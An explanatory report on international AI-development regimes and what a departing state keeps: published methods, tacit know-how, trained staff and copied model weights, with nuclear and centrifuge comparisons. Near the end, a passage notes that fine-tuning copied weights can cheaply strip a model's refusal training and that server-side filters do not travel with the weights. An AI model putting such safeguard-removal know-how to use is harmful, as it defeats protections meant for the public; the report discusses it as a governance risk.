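# Knowledge, model weights and trained people that a state keeps after leaving an international AI regime

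## Joint AI research and what happens when a member leaves

Since the late 2010s, researchers and think tanks have proposed that groups of states develop advanced artificial intelligence together, much as European states built the physics laboratory CERN in the 1950s. The member states would fund a joint laboratory, govern it together and share what it produces. An AI regime is the agreement around such a laboratory, together with its member states, rules and shared benefits. A state that left the regime would keep some of what it had received, such as methods its scientists had read about, files on its own computers, and people who had trained at the laboratory and come home. No such regime exists yet, so the evidence has to come from proposals, from the way AI systems work, and from older cooperation over nuclear technology, chemical weapons, defence and space.

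### Training, weights and compute

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a much smaller body of code that calculates with them. Training finds good values for the weights. A computer feeds the model an example, compares the output with the right answer, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over an enormous quantity of text or other data. What the model has learned is stored in the weights, so anyone with the weights, the code and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

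"Compute" means both the calculating work and the machines that do it. The work is usually measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, uses an estimate of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the best of its time.

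Running a finished model, called inference, costs little for one answer but a great deal for millions of users. The owner can run the model and let other people send it questions over the internet. This is called hosted access, and it usually goes through an API, an interface for other people's software. The owner can instead hand over the weights. Some developers post theirs publicly, and users can download these "open-weight" models and run them on their own hardware, as CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* explains.

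### Why states might pool AI research

Countries have reason to develop AI jointly mostly because of money. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that each country's cost of using AI is proportional to its number of users, while training a model costs one huge sum however many people use it. Ten countries that each train their own model pay that sum ten times. They project that the cost of the leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028, and that of the leading computing cluster from $3 billion to $20.6 billion. They warn that the method behind these figures is unreliable, and some forecasts they cite are much higher. Anthropic's chief executive had expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while they project $1.1 billion for that year.

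Most states have neither the money nor the computing power to do this alone. According to the same memo, the United States holds about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%. Other states can rent AI from the United States or China and risk a price rise or a cutoff, or they can use less AI and fall behind. At a Paris summit in December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said that the United States and China had restricted access to leading technology over the past year, according to HotNews.ro's *„Urgența” situației cu care se confruntă europenii în fața SUA*.

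The other argument for joint research is talent. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers as coming from or working in countries other than the United States and China. That count is generous, since it includes anyone born outside the two countries who now works in California.

Some authors want a joint laboratory because they think competing states will cut corners on safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes three proposals under which only an international body could train models above a certain threshold. Tolga Bilge sets the threshold at 10²³ FLOP, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil set it at 10²⁴, and Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues define it by risk. GPT-4's training compute was already twenty times the higher of the two FLOP thresholds.

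### Four designs

The most detailed proposal is William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought. It ends with a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the satellite consortium that the United States and its partners founded in 1964. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply. Other states, including China, could buy in, and so could companies, but companies would have no vote. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and votes, and the other eight founders would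 share 15%.

Members would get a share of the profits in proportion to their investment, a say in decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. The organisation would own the models and the intellectual property, so nearly everything a member receives would be a payment, a permission or a service. The exceptions are physical: the half of the computing capacity that would be located in founding states other than the United States, and the part of the encrypted weights that each founder would hold if the technology allows it.

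MacAskill's draft has no withdrawal article, but its terms for non-members roughly show what a state would lose by leaving. A state outside the organisation is "in good standing" if it trains nothing above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission and attacks no member. It then gets a fraction of the profits, can buy hosted access to the models that the organisation opens up, and can trade in AI products. A member that left and kept to those limits would therefore lose its votes and its chip purchases. It might also lose the return on its investment, for which the draft has no rule. A member that left to train its own frontier model would lose all AI-related trade. MacAskill calls the draft work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong.

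Belfield's design is older (the paper is dated September 2024 and appeared online in July 2025) and more openly American. The United States would lead a partnership with AI companies and with liberal democracies such as the United Kingdom, EU states, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. It follows the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid in at one of three tiers, and the tier reflected how much technology a partner received and its place in the queue. Members would use the AI models centrally or, if security were good enough, licensed bodies in each country would receive the weights. The project could sell members its old chips once it had moved on to newer ones.

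Belfield covers leaving in half a sentence, saying that allies and companies "could always withdraw participation". He sets no terms for withdrawal and presents the option as an advantage of the design. Because the United States would make the final decisions, the chance that partners might leave would oblige it to keep most of them on board.

The Oxford-hosted blueprint of November 2025, by Abecassis and 28 co-authors, proposes a project with no American leader. It is for "bridge powers", countries with real AI talent, data and computing capacity but too little of each to stay at the frontier alone, though it doesn't list them. Members would get guaranteed, cheap access to the joint models and regular sharing of research findings. The founders would choose between licensing the models, hosting them centrally and releasing them openly. The blueprint has no exit provision, but it describes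 what members would gain even if the project never reached the frontier, including researchers drawn home from abroad, good datasets, domestic firms that understand the technology, and infrastructure. It presents these gains as insurance for countries that join, but a member that left could keep much the same things.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), published by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a joint AI research institution founded by EU and European Economic Area states plus the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. It would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years. Full members would vote and have access to the most sensitive models, while partial members would pay less and be limited to lower-security work. The institution would restrict access to its models as they grew more dangerous, moving from open release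 to licensed weights to hosted access only.

Of the four designs, only this one covers how membership might end badly. The board could suspend a member's votes, restrict its access to sensitive technology and, for serious breaches, expel it. Voluntary departure is mentioned only in brackets, where the report notes that members of the original CERN commit their money for at least seven years and are then in theory free to leave. Elsewhere, the report lists scientists taking techniques back to their home institutions as a benefit of membership, but this would be a benefit only until their government left.

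All four texts propose starting joint research, which probably explains why they don't cover how it would end. The omission still matters, because how much to hand over, and when, depends on what happens if a member leaves.

### A European laboratory on paper

The closest thing to a real case is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which France, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy, Finland, Luxembourg and Poland launched on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) presents it as a public-private venture. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*, the states are preparing a consortium to pool public computing capacity, and the consortium will own a non-profit laboratory that hires the researchers and picks the projects. Other states can join. The laboratory is meant to go beyond today's language models and work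 on models of the physical world and new learning methods. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* reports that it will follow open-science principles.

The founders put the resources for the first phase at over €1 billion, about a thirtieth of what Petropoulos and colleagues ask for. The private partners' share combines money, computing time and engineering help, and the launch announcement does not give the cash amount. The seven states are also studying a contribution of 100 million processor-hours a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night, less than half the number in Germany's Jupiter supercomputer. Operations should start in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. There is therefore no membership to leave yet. The founders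 have also not fixed the licences for results, models and weights, as Libnanews notes, and those licences will determine much of what a departing state could keep.

Two other announcements that autumn were part of the same trend, though neither set up an AI regime. In October, the CERN laboratory and the French company Mistral AI signed a statement of intent to build a physics model. The November announcement was of a French-led centre for AI in defence, covered in Euronews' *France to spearhead new AI defence resilience centre with partner nations* (2026).

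### Benefits that flow and benefits already handed over

Designers want members to lose something by leaving, partly because they hope to stop an AI race. MacAskill's main reason for an international project is that a temporary monopoly would let the developers slow down at dangerous moments. He thinks being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. A member that leaves and trains its own frontier model ends the monopoly. The other reason is that members pay for training before they have a usable model, so a state could pay for one run, take the weights and let the others fund the next.

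There is also a case against making it very hard to leave, which follows from Belfield's point about walking out. Where one state has the final word, the smaller members' only leverage may be the threat to leave, and that threat isn't credible if leaving would do them too much harm.

Only benefits that a state would lose by leaving can deter it from leaving. Computing time, hosted access and new results are recallable benefits, because they arrive continuously and the other members can stop them. A file that a member has already copied, or a method its engineers have already learned, is a retained asset, which stays useful after the state has left. Suppose, for illustration, that hosted access is worth 10 a year to a member. If the member holds no weights, it loses 10 a year by leaving. If it holds a copy of last year's model and can get 6 a year from running it at home, it loses only 4.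 Handing over weights therefore makes the remaining benefits easier to give up, at least until the old model falls too far behind newer ones.

| Can the others take it back? | Benefit | What happens on departure |
|---|---|---|
| Recallable | Time on joint computers, hosted access, new results and models, votes, the right to buy new chips | The other members stop the supply |
| Partly recallable | Chips already delivered, data centres on the member's soil, weights under licence at a monitored site | Replacements, support and permission end; the object or a copy may stay in use |
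| Not recallable | Published methods, weights copied outside any control, practical skill, trained nationals | The state keeps them |

Better technology could change the middle row. Belfield describes chips with a small extra processor that needs a regularly renewed certificate from another party. Without the certificate, the chip slows down or stops. Such chips would make delivered hardware close to recallable, but these features were still in development when he wrote.

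### Three kinds of departure

A state withdraws lawfully by announcing its departure and waiting out a notice period. Some other draft AI treaties have articles for this. The notice period gives the remaining members time to close off sensitive work, but it also gives the departing state time to collect whatever it can still reach. A long minimum commitment like CERN's seven years would delay the problem, but seven years is a very long time in AI, equal to the gap between GPT-2's release in 2019 and the models of 2026.

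When the other members expel a state, they can shut its accounts before informing it, which prevents last-minute copying. But Petropoulos and colleagues give unauthorised technology transfer as a ground for expulsion, and by the time a board votes on that, the technology has usually already been transferred. An expelled state also has little reason to honour earlier promises about what it kept.

The worst case for the other members is probably a member that copies weights from a licensed site, or secretly trains above the limit, while staying in the regime. Until someone proves the breach, it keeps receiving benefits that the regime could withdraw and adds to the assets it would keep if it left. Belfield proposes inspections modelled on nuclear ones, with an international agency monitoring the licensed bodies for copying and dangerous further training. The comparison is weaker than it looks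 because copying a file, unlike removing uranium from a store, leaves no shortfall in the accounts.

Proof might not help anyway, because enforcement under MacAskill's draft is a major decision and needs two-thirds of the votes. The United States has 52%, so the other members could not enforce anything against it without its consent. MacAskill wants two safeguards in case the United States seizes the machines once AGI exists. The leaders of every founding state would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and the weights would stay encrypted unless two-thirds of the founders agreed to unlock them.

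## Published methods and tacit know-how

A departing state's scientists keep what they read and learned to do at the joint laboratory, even if encryption stops the state from unlocking a model's weights. Some of this knowledge is already public, some is secret, and some has never been written down, so how much the state gains depends on which kind its scientists take with them.

### What the builders of a frontier model know

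An architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns a model's input into its output. Almost every leading language model is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017. Many add a "mixture of experts", which saves computing by sending each piece of text through only part of the network. Explanations of both are public, but the details of the best closed models are harder to find. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, for example, left out the model's size and architecture, the hardware, the training compute and the construction of the dataset.

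Developers are at least as secretive about how they prepare data. They collect text, remove junk and duplicates, and decide how much code or mathematics to include. Most of the raw material is on the open internet, as Abecassis and colleagues point out, but the most expensive part, which experts write or label, is usually private. Some good datasets are public. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that the makers of one, DCLM, claim a tenfold reduction in training compute. But most older web datasets in the same comparison came within a factor of three of each other.

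Papers list training settings, such as how far to adjust the weights at each step and how many examples to process together, but a list doesn't help much when something else changes. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer with an older training method, SGD, when they processed more than 128 examples at a time. Another group found settings that nearly closed the gap between SGD and the usual method, Adam, though researchers had long thought SGD was simply worse.

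After the initial training on text, developers use reinforcement learning. They have the model attempt tasks, then adjust its weights according to its score. An "environment" is a set of tasks with a way of scoring the attempts, such as programming problems with tests that the code must pass. The algorithms are published, partly because the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own in 2025, but the big companies mostly keep their environments private.

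Cluster engineering means keeping thousands of chips working on one training run. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024) records 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours. Published software can divide the work among the chips, but engineers learn to diagnose the faults by running such clusters. Researchers also learn to judge experiments through practice, including many wrong guesses. Testing every idea at full size would be too expensive, so they try ideas on small models and guess which gains will survive in larger ones.

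Scientists from the member states would see a joint laboratory's secret data recipes and environments. That knowledge would give a departing state an advantage over countries that had never joined, while published papers would not, because outsiders can read them too.

### Why publication is irreversible

Once a paper is published, nobody knows who has a copy, and trying to suppress it can make matters worse. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi describe what happened when the American magazine *The Progressive* planned an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1979. The writer had pieced together conjectures about the bomb's design. The US Department of Energy went to court to stop him and lost, and its attempt effectively confirmed some of his guesses. The case also made gathering bomb information a libertarian cause. A student working for the American Civil Liberties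 Union then found a detailed technical report from 1956, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory.

A project that publishes nothing still shows, by succeeding, that its goal is achievable. Many people in France thought an atomic bomb was too ambitious for any country but a superpower until Britain tested one in 1952. Two years later, the French government committed to building its own. An AI regime that released a model but kept its method secret would likewise show everyone, including former members, that such a model could be built.

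A joint laboratory must therefore choose between publishing its methods, which it can never undo, and keeping them secret, although members can still take them when they leave. Publishing early at least removes one advantage of joining just to collect the methods and leave.

### A method is worth less on a small computer

A state may fully understand a method but lack the chips to use it. Researchers used to treat methods and chips as separate, assuming that a better method reduced the computing needed by the same proportion for everyone. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption.

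Gundlach and colleagues use a measure called compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs compute *C* to reach some level of performance, and a new one reaches the same level with *C*/*f*(*C*). The gain is *f*(*C*), so a value of 10 means the new method needs a tenth of the compute. An earlier study by Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that better methods made the training of language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know where that figure came from and whether the gain changes with *C*.

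Researchers began with a small Transformer, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements saved less than half the compute. The improvements also overlapped, so the total gain over the LSTM, the older design that the Transformer replaced, was 7.9-fold rather than the 21.7-fold predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

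Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the training runs of 2023 gave a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. Dividing compute better between model size and data multiplied this by another 3.7, and the smaller improvements brought the total to 3,360-fold. The earlier estimate was 6.5 times as large. The difference could come from better data, improvements they did not test or errors in the extrapolation.

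For very small training runs (about 10¹⁶ FLOPs), the same history of improvements might be worth only a factor of 20. Hardware alone would improve by a factor of 32 in ten years under Moore's law, the old rule of thumb for chip progress. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with more compute gain more from each new method.

Scale dependence seems to hurt a medium-sized country far less than a university group. A single modern AI chip can do 10¹⁶ operations, the low end of the scale, in well under a minute, so every government has access to far more compute than that. If the gain rises smoothly between the two points, a state with a hundredth of the compute behind the 2023 figure would still get a gain of roughly 600, though this is a rough interpolation.

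The extrapolation is also long, since the largest model in these experiments had 29 million weights and OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020. The results are sensitive to small errors in the trend, and they don't cover reinforcement learning or anything after 2023. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding but suggests another explanation, that researchers may have found methods that favour large computers because they had ever larger computers to use. If so, a departing state with less hardware could set its scientists to look for methods that suit the hardware it has.

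*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) is more optimistic about small developers. It models how cheaper AI systems catch up with the frontier and argues that scale-dependent progress of this kind would not prevent them from doing so. A leading company could slow the process by keeping its innovations secret, but in the paper's model small developers still catch up in the long run, provided that some shared progress continues.

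Better methods let a state do more with each unit of compute, but it still needs the compute. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, according to Abecassis and colleagues. If each chip has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40% of that, Jupiter could repeat a training run of GPT-4's size in about 24 days, provided it did nothing else. A country with such a machine could make good use of old published methods outside any regime, but it would need many more chips for a current frontier run. A country with a few hundred chips would have little use for the methods except to improve or adapt models that others had trained.

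### Skill that documents don't carry

The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that people know more than they can tell. Few people who can ride a bicycle could write instructions that would keep a beginner upright. Tacit know-how is skill that people gain through practice and contact with skilled people and can't fully write down. Codified knowledge is knowledge that people can put into words, equations, diagrams or code.

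In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins followed British groups that were trying to build a TEA laser, a new type of gas laser from Canada, and found that the work depended on tacit know-how. No group succeeded from written accounts alone. Every group that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had a working laser, and some groups failed even with that contact. For example, one connecting wire had to be short. Scientists who copied the layout of a working machine got a short wire without realising that the length mattered, while others could follow the circuit diagram correctly, make the wire too long and end up with a laser that didn't work.

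The comparison is weaker for software. A complete copy of a laboratory's code includes the equivalent of the short wire, and it runs the same way for a newcomer as for its author. But a newcomer who has different chips or wants a bigger model must change a setting without knowing why it is there. A departing state with the full code could therefore repeat old work more easily than Collins's physicists could, and might still struggle to extend it.

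### Could anyone forget how to build the bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear weapons could be partly uninvented, even though the physics is in textbooks. If all design work stopped for long enough, perhaps two generations, the designers would die without passing on their skills. Their successors could still build a bomb from the documents, but they would have to reinvent much of it.

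Some of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current and former staff of the American weapons laboratories. Designers said their computer programs, which ran to as many as a million lines, still left out important physics, so they needed judgement to know when to trust the results. A new designer took about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft and given up, and another thought the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

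The other evidence is the record of how the bomb spread. The table uses the dates in MacKenzie's book.

| Programme | Start to first test | Help with bomb design from an earlier programme |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942–1945 | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945–1949 | A spy's detailed description of the Nagasaki bomb, but nobody who had worked on it |
| Britain | 1947–1952 | A manual compiled from memory, and people who had worked at Los Alamos |
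| France | 1955–1960 | None known |
| China | About 1955–1964 | Some Soviet data on implosion, but nobody who had designed a bomb |

Soviet scientists set out to copy the American bomb design but still had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The British had former members of the Los Alamos team but didn't know how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium. They first planned for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, but had more than 5,000 by 1952. According to American officials, China later gave Pakistan the design of a bomb that had already worked, and Pakistan took several years to master it.

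The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because every one of these programmes also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and MacKenzie concedes that nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. Britain had experienced people and took longer than the Soviet Union, which had only documents, but Stalin gave his project absolute priority while other parts of the British state held on to their skilled staff. The first foreign tests also all seem to have worked, which counts against the view that local skill is decisive. The designers had a motive to stress their own judgement, because many were arguing against a ban on nuclear testing.

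The comparison with AI is flawed in several ways. Nuclear tests were rare and destroyed nearby instruments, whereas developers can measure errors continuously during a training run. Copies of a program are also identical, unlike bombs, which always differ slightly. A state leaving an AI regime would not face a two-generation gap in experience, since its scientists would come home with their skills fresh.

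The difference between basic and advanced designs does apply to AI. Simple, bulky bombs tolerate small variations. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees had mostly worked on compact modern weapons, which can fail after a small change in conditions, and their judgement mattered most there. Frontier AI laboratories are in a similar position because they rely on small experiments to predict the results of very large training runs. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing compute between model size and data. The rule was wrong, partly because they had derived it from small models, and another laboratory corrected it two years later. Anyone repeating a training run from two years ago can simply use the corrected rule.

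### The centrifuge case

The best evidence against a lasting skill barrier comes from gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to separate the isotope that bombs need. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and concluded that nearly all states could build the basic 1960s design without foreign help or controlled materials. Fourteen countries had succeeded with "only a minimum of technical and human resources" (quoted in Nextgov's *Expert*, 2014).

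The projects could be very small. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces another passage of Kemp's article, in which he says that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and might cost as little as $20 million. Kemp argues that this is possible because the technology has stood still while states' general engineering ability has grown, so tools that were once state of the art are now ordinary.

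Kemp and MacKenzie can both be right, because enriching uranium and designing a bomb are different jobs. It is also unclear how far the lessons of the independent programmes apply to the ones that worried governments most. In an early study for the US Atomic Energy Commission, the contractor Union Carbide found that even a relatively underdeveloped country could secretly build a small centrifuge plant, but would need foreign help to do it quickly. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* adds that this later happened when Pakistan used stolen European technology and Iran had help from Pakistan. Such help can save a state years, even if it may not determine whether the state succeeds.

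Saving a few years matters much more in AI than it did with centrifuges, because a 1960s centrifuge still enriches uranium, while the best AI model of three years ago is far behind current ones. Kemp's argument applies well to a fixed level of AI capability, since better chips, software and textbooks make that level easier to reach, but it applies poorly to the moving frontier. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run of 2026 will cost $1.1 billion, 55 times Kemp's figure for a whole centrifuge plant.

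In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp also makes an exception for management, saying that a state must know how to run a research and development programme and that Libya and possibly Iraq seem to have failed at this. This management skill is also tacit know-how, though it belongs to an organisation more than to any one engineer. A government that had helped manage a joint laboratory for several years would probably have learned a good deal of it.

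### What AI companies show so far

DeepSeek, which belongs to a Chinese hedge fund, is the closest AI parallel to one of Kemp's centrifuge programmes. It released models in December 2024 and January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. Abecassis and colleagues say that DeepSeek and the French company Mistral got near the frontier for less money by using new architectures and keeping a narrow focus. It seems that a capable group can get most of the way to the frontier using the open literature and its own work.

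Reading papers is not enough. DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run for its V3 model at about $5.6 million, but that figure excludes the earlier research and experiments, in which its staff acquired much of their skill. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had also run a cluster of about 10,000 AI chips for years beforehand. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, so the open literature may not have been its only source.

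Meta, by contrast, had plenty of compute and data but still seemed to struggle to reach the frontier. Abecassis and colleagues think this was partly because it had too few leading researchers. Meta's managers may have agreed, since in 2025 they offered very large pay packages to researchers at rival companies. But one company is weak evidence, and poor management would look much the same from outside.

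One estimate of how few people have the necessary skill comes from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a giant compute budget to develop a frontier model. Trusting someone with that budget is a stricter test than whether they could do the job, and Luan, like the bomb designers, had some reason to stress how rare his colleagues' skills are. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the figure and would let an international agency interview researchers who had worked on restricted AI topics and track where they live and work.

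On this evidence, a state with good engineers and enough chips could probably build a model somewhat behind the frontier from published work alone. Experience from a joint laboratory would help it get there sooner and waste fewer large training runs. That experience would matter most to a state that wanted to compete at the frontier, where published papers are missing or out of date.

### When AI systems do the research

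AI systems that write code, run experiments and interpret the results could change where this know-how is held. A similar shift happened earlier with nuclear weapons. MacKenzie describes how programmers put into software knowledge that designers had once carried in their heads, and how later programmes could buy equipment that the first ones had to invent. Iraq bought a good deal of such equipment before 1991, but MacKenzie and Spinardi point out in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that its engineers still needed time to learn to use it well.

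An AI researcher built on a neural network can learn from examples, unlike a bomb code, whose rules a programmer has to state. The designer who gave up on his textbook couldn't state them. If a joint laboratory trained a model on its records of experiments, including the failures, the model might pick up some of the judgement that its scientists couldn't explain. Part of their tacit know-how would then be in the weights, where anyone with the file could copy it. A state that left with a copy could keep something close to the abilities of an experienced research team.

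If the laboratory let members use the model only through hosted access, the know-how would instead be a benefit that it could withdraw from a state that left. That state's own scientists might also have lost some of their skill by then, because people who leave experiments to a machine get less practice.

A copied research model would still need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers an extreme case in which better algorithms improve AI capabilities only as long as the developer has enough training compute to exploit them. Automating research could then produce a leap in algorithm quality, but the developer would need more hardware to get the full benefit. A state that left the regime with such a model and a small cluster might have more good ideas than it had the compute to test.

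## Copied model weights

A state that leaves with a copy of a model's weights can run the model at home from the first day if it has the code and enough chips. Mistral Large 4 is a useful example of what this involves because its developer, Mistral, has published the weights and many of the technical details. Mistral posted the weights on the download site Hugging Face on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

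### Fourteen minutes to copy

The model has about 1,050 billion weights, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. If each weight takes up one byte, the file is 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. A link that carries 10 gigabits a second, which is ordinary in a data centre, can copy it in 14 minutes. A fast home connection of one gigabit a second would need two hours and 20 minutes, and a drive big enough for the file fits in a shirt pocket. A notice period of several months therefore does not stop a member that can read the file from copying it before leaving.

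The state also needs the code that runs the model. Free programs can run most public models, though support for a new one may come late. When Mistral released the previous version, Large 3, it hadn't had time to add the model to one popular software library and asked volunteers to do it. A joint laboratory might use private software. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, point out that code mostly can't be run without the libraries it depends on. A departing state would have to copy those libraries too or write replacements, which good engineers could probably do if the model was a fairly standard Transformer.

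### How many chips the copy needs

The chips must hold the whole file in fast memory while the model runs. Solaiman and colleagues put the total memory needed at about 20% more than the weights alone, which gives 1.26 terabytes here, though very long documents need more. The state would need nine of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes each, or 16 of the older H100s, which have 80 gigabytes each. At the early-2025 prices in the same paper, the H200s would cost about $290,000 and the H100s about $400,000, not including servers and electricity.

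That is enough for one running copy, which can answer many people at once but not a whole country. Large 4 is a mixture of experts and uses only about 52 billion of its weights for each token, the word or part of a word that a model handles in one step. Each of those weights requires roughly two operations, so a token takes about 10¹¹. If a million people each used 10,000 tokens a day, or about 7,500 English words, they would need about 10²¹ operations a day. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at a tenth of that, does nearly 10¹⁹ a day. The state would therefore need about 120 chips, or perhaps 360 to handle busy hours.

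Almost any government could afford that, but it only covers people asking questions. AI agents that work through long tasks use far more computing power. A chart from Mistral shows leading open models using millions of tokens for an average programming task. If each of the million users gave an agent one such task a day, the state might need thousands or tens of thousands of chips, depending on how much earlier work the software could reuse.

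### Smaller copies

Engineers can shrink the file by storing each weight less precisely. The software company Unsloth compressed Large 4 this way and tested how often the compressed model's first choice for the next token matches the original's. Except in the first row, the file sizes and test results below come from Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*. The copying times and chip counts follow from the file sizes, with the same 20% allowance.

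| Version | File size | Copying time at 10 gigabits a second | H200 chips to run it | Same first choice as the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per weight | 1,050 GB | 14 minutes | 9 | Baseline |
| 4-bit | 605 GB | 8 minutes | 6 | 97.8% |
| 2-bit | 378 GB | 5 minutes | 4 | 95.6% |
| 1-bit | 233 GB | 3 minutes | 2 | 90.6% |

Unsloth says the smallest version should fit on a desktop computer with 256 gigabytes of memory, so it doesn't need data-centre chips. Unsloth ran the tests itself, though, and matching nine tokens in ten is worse than it sounds. Many of the differences will be harmless synonyms, but a long program contains thousands of tokens, and one wrong token can break it. A state that had data-centre chips would keep the full file and use the small one where it needed a portable copy.

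### Retraining and removing safeguards

Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model, or train it a little further on new examples. A state might use its laws, its language or its military records. Solaiman and colleagues report that fully fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. At the same ratio of memory to weights, Large 4 would need 8.4 terabytes, the memory of about 60 H200s. Methods that need less memory leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of extra numbers.

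Further training can also remove a model's safeguards. Mistral says that Large 4 refuses 96.6% of malicious requests about cyberattacks, but the model learned to refuse in training, and more training can undo that. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes this as cheap and easy, and cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training by accident. Developers who host a model can also filter questions and answers, but the filters run on their servers and aren't part of a copy of the weights. If a joint laboratory trained its model to refuse work on weapons, a former member with a copy could probably reverse that in a few days.

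### What the copy lacks

Copied weights do not include improvements the laboratory makes after the copy is taken. Mistral opened a preview of Large 4 on 6 October and spent the next three weeks on more reinforcement learning. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of completing tasks by typing commands, rose from 28% to 41%. A state that had copied the preview and left the regime would have missed that gain and every later one. How quickly a copy loses its value depends on the pace of progress elsewhere.

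The state could try to make the improvements itself, but most of what it would need is not in the weights file. Özcan and colleagues note that nobody can reproduce a model from scratch without its training code and data, which developers often withhold even when they publish the weights. Training data can be easy to carry. The Pile, a well-known public training set, takes up only 1,346 gigabytes, according to Solaiman and colleagues. But a member might be able to read the weights at a licensed site without ever having access to the training data.

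The optimiser state is missing too. During training, the Adam method keeps two running averages for every weight, which summarise its recent adjustments. At four bytes each, these averages would take up another 8.4 terabytes for a model of this size. Developers need them to resume a training run exactly where it stopped, but rarely publish them because users can run the model without them. Their absence is a minor obstacle, because a state can restart the averages from zero and accept less stable training at first.

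A former member would probably miss the laboratory's research tools more, such as the environments for reinforcement learning and the tests that show whether a change has helped. It would also have nobody to ask for help when the model failed in an odd way. It would need many more chips to train a model than to run one. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips (Lautier, *Mistral Large 4*), about 400 times the number of H200s that could run it.

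### Nobody can prove the last copy is gone

If a departing state agrees to delete its copy of the weights, inspectors can watch technicians wipe the drives in a data centre and check that the drives are empty, but this would not reveal another copy stored elsewhere. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, calls verifiable deletion "an unsolved problem". Even a state that had deleted every copy might have no way to convince other states.

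Normal training makes this harder because developers run many instances of the weights on different chips and save checkpoints, which are copies of the model at successive stages. A member that hosted part of the joint computing would have legitimately handled many copies before it left.

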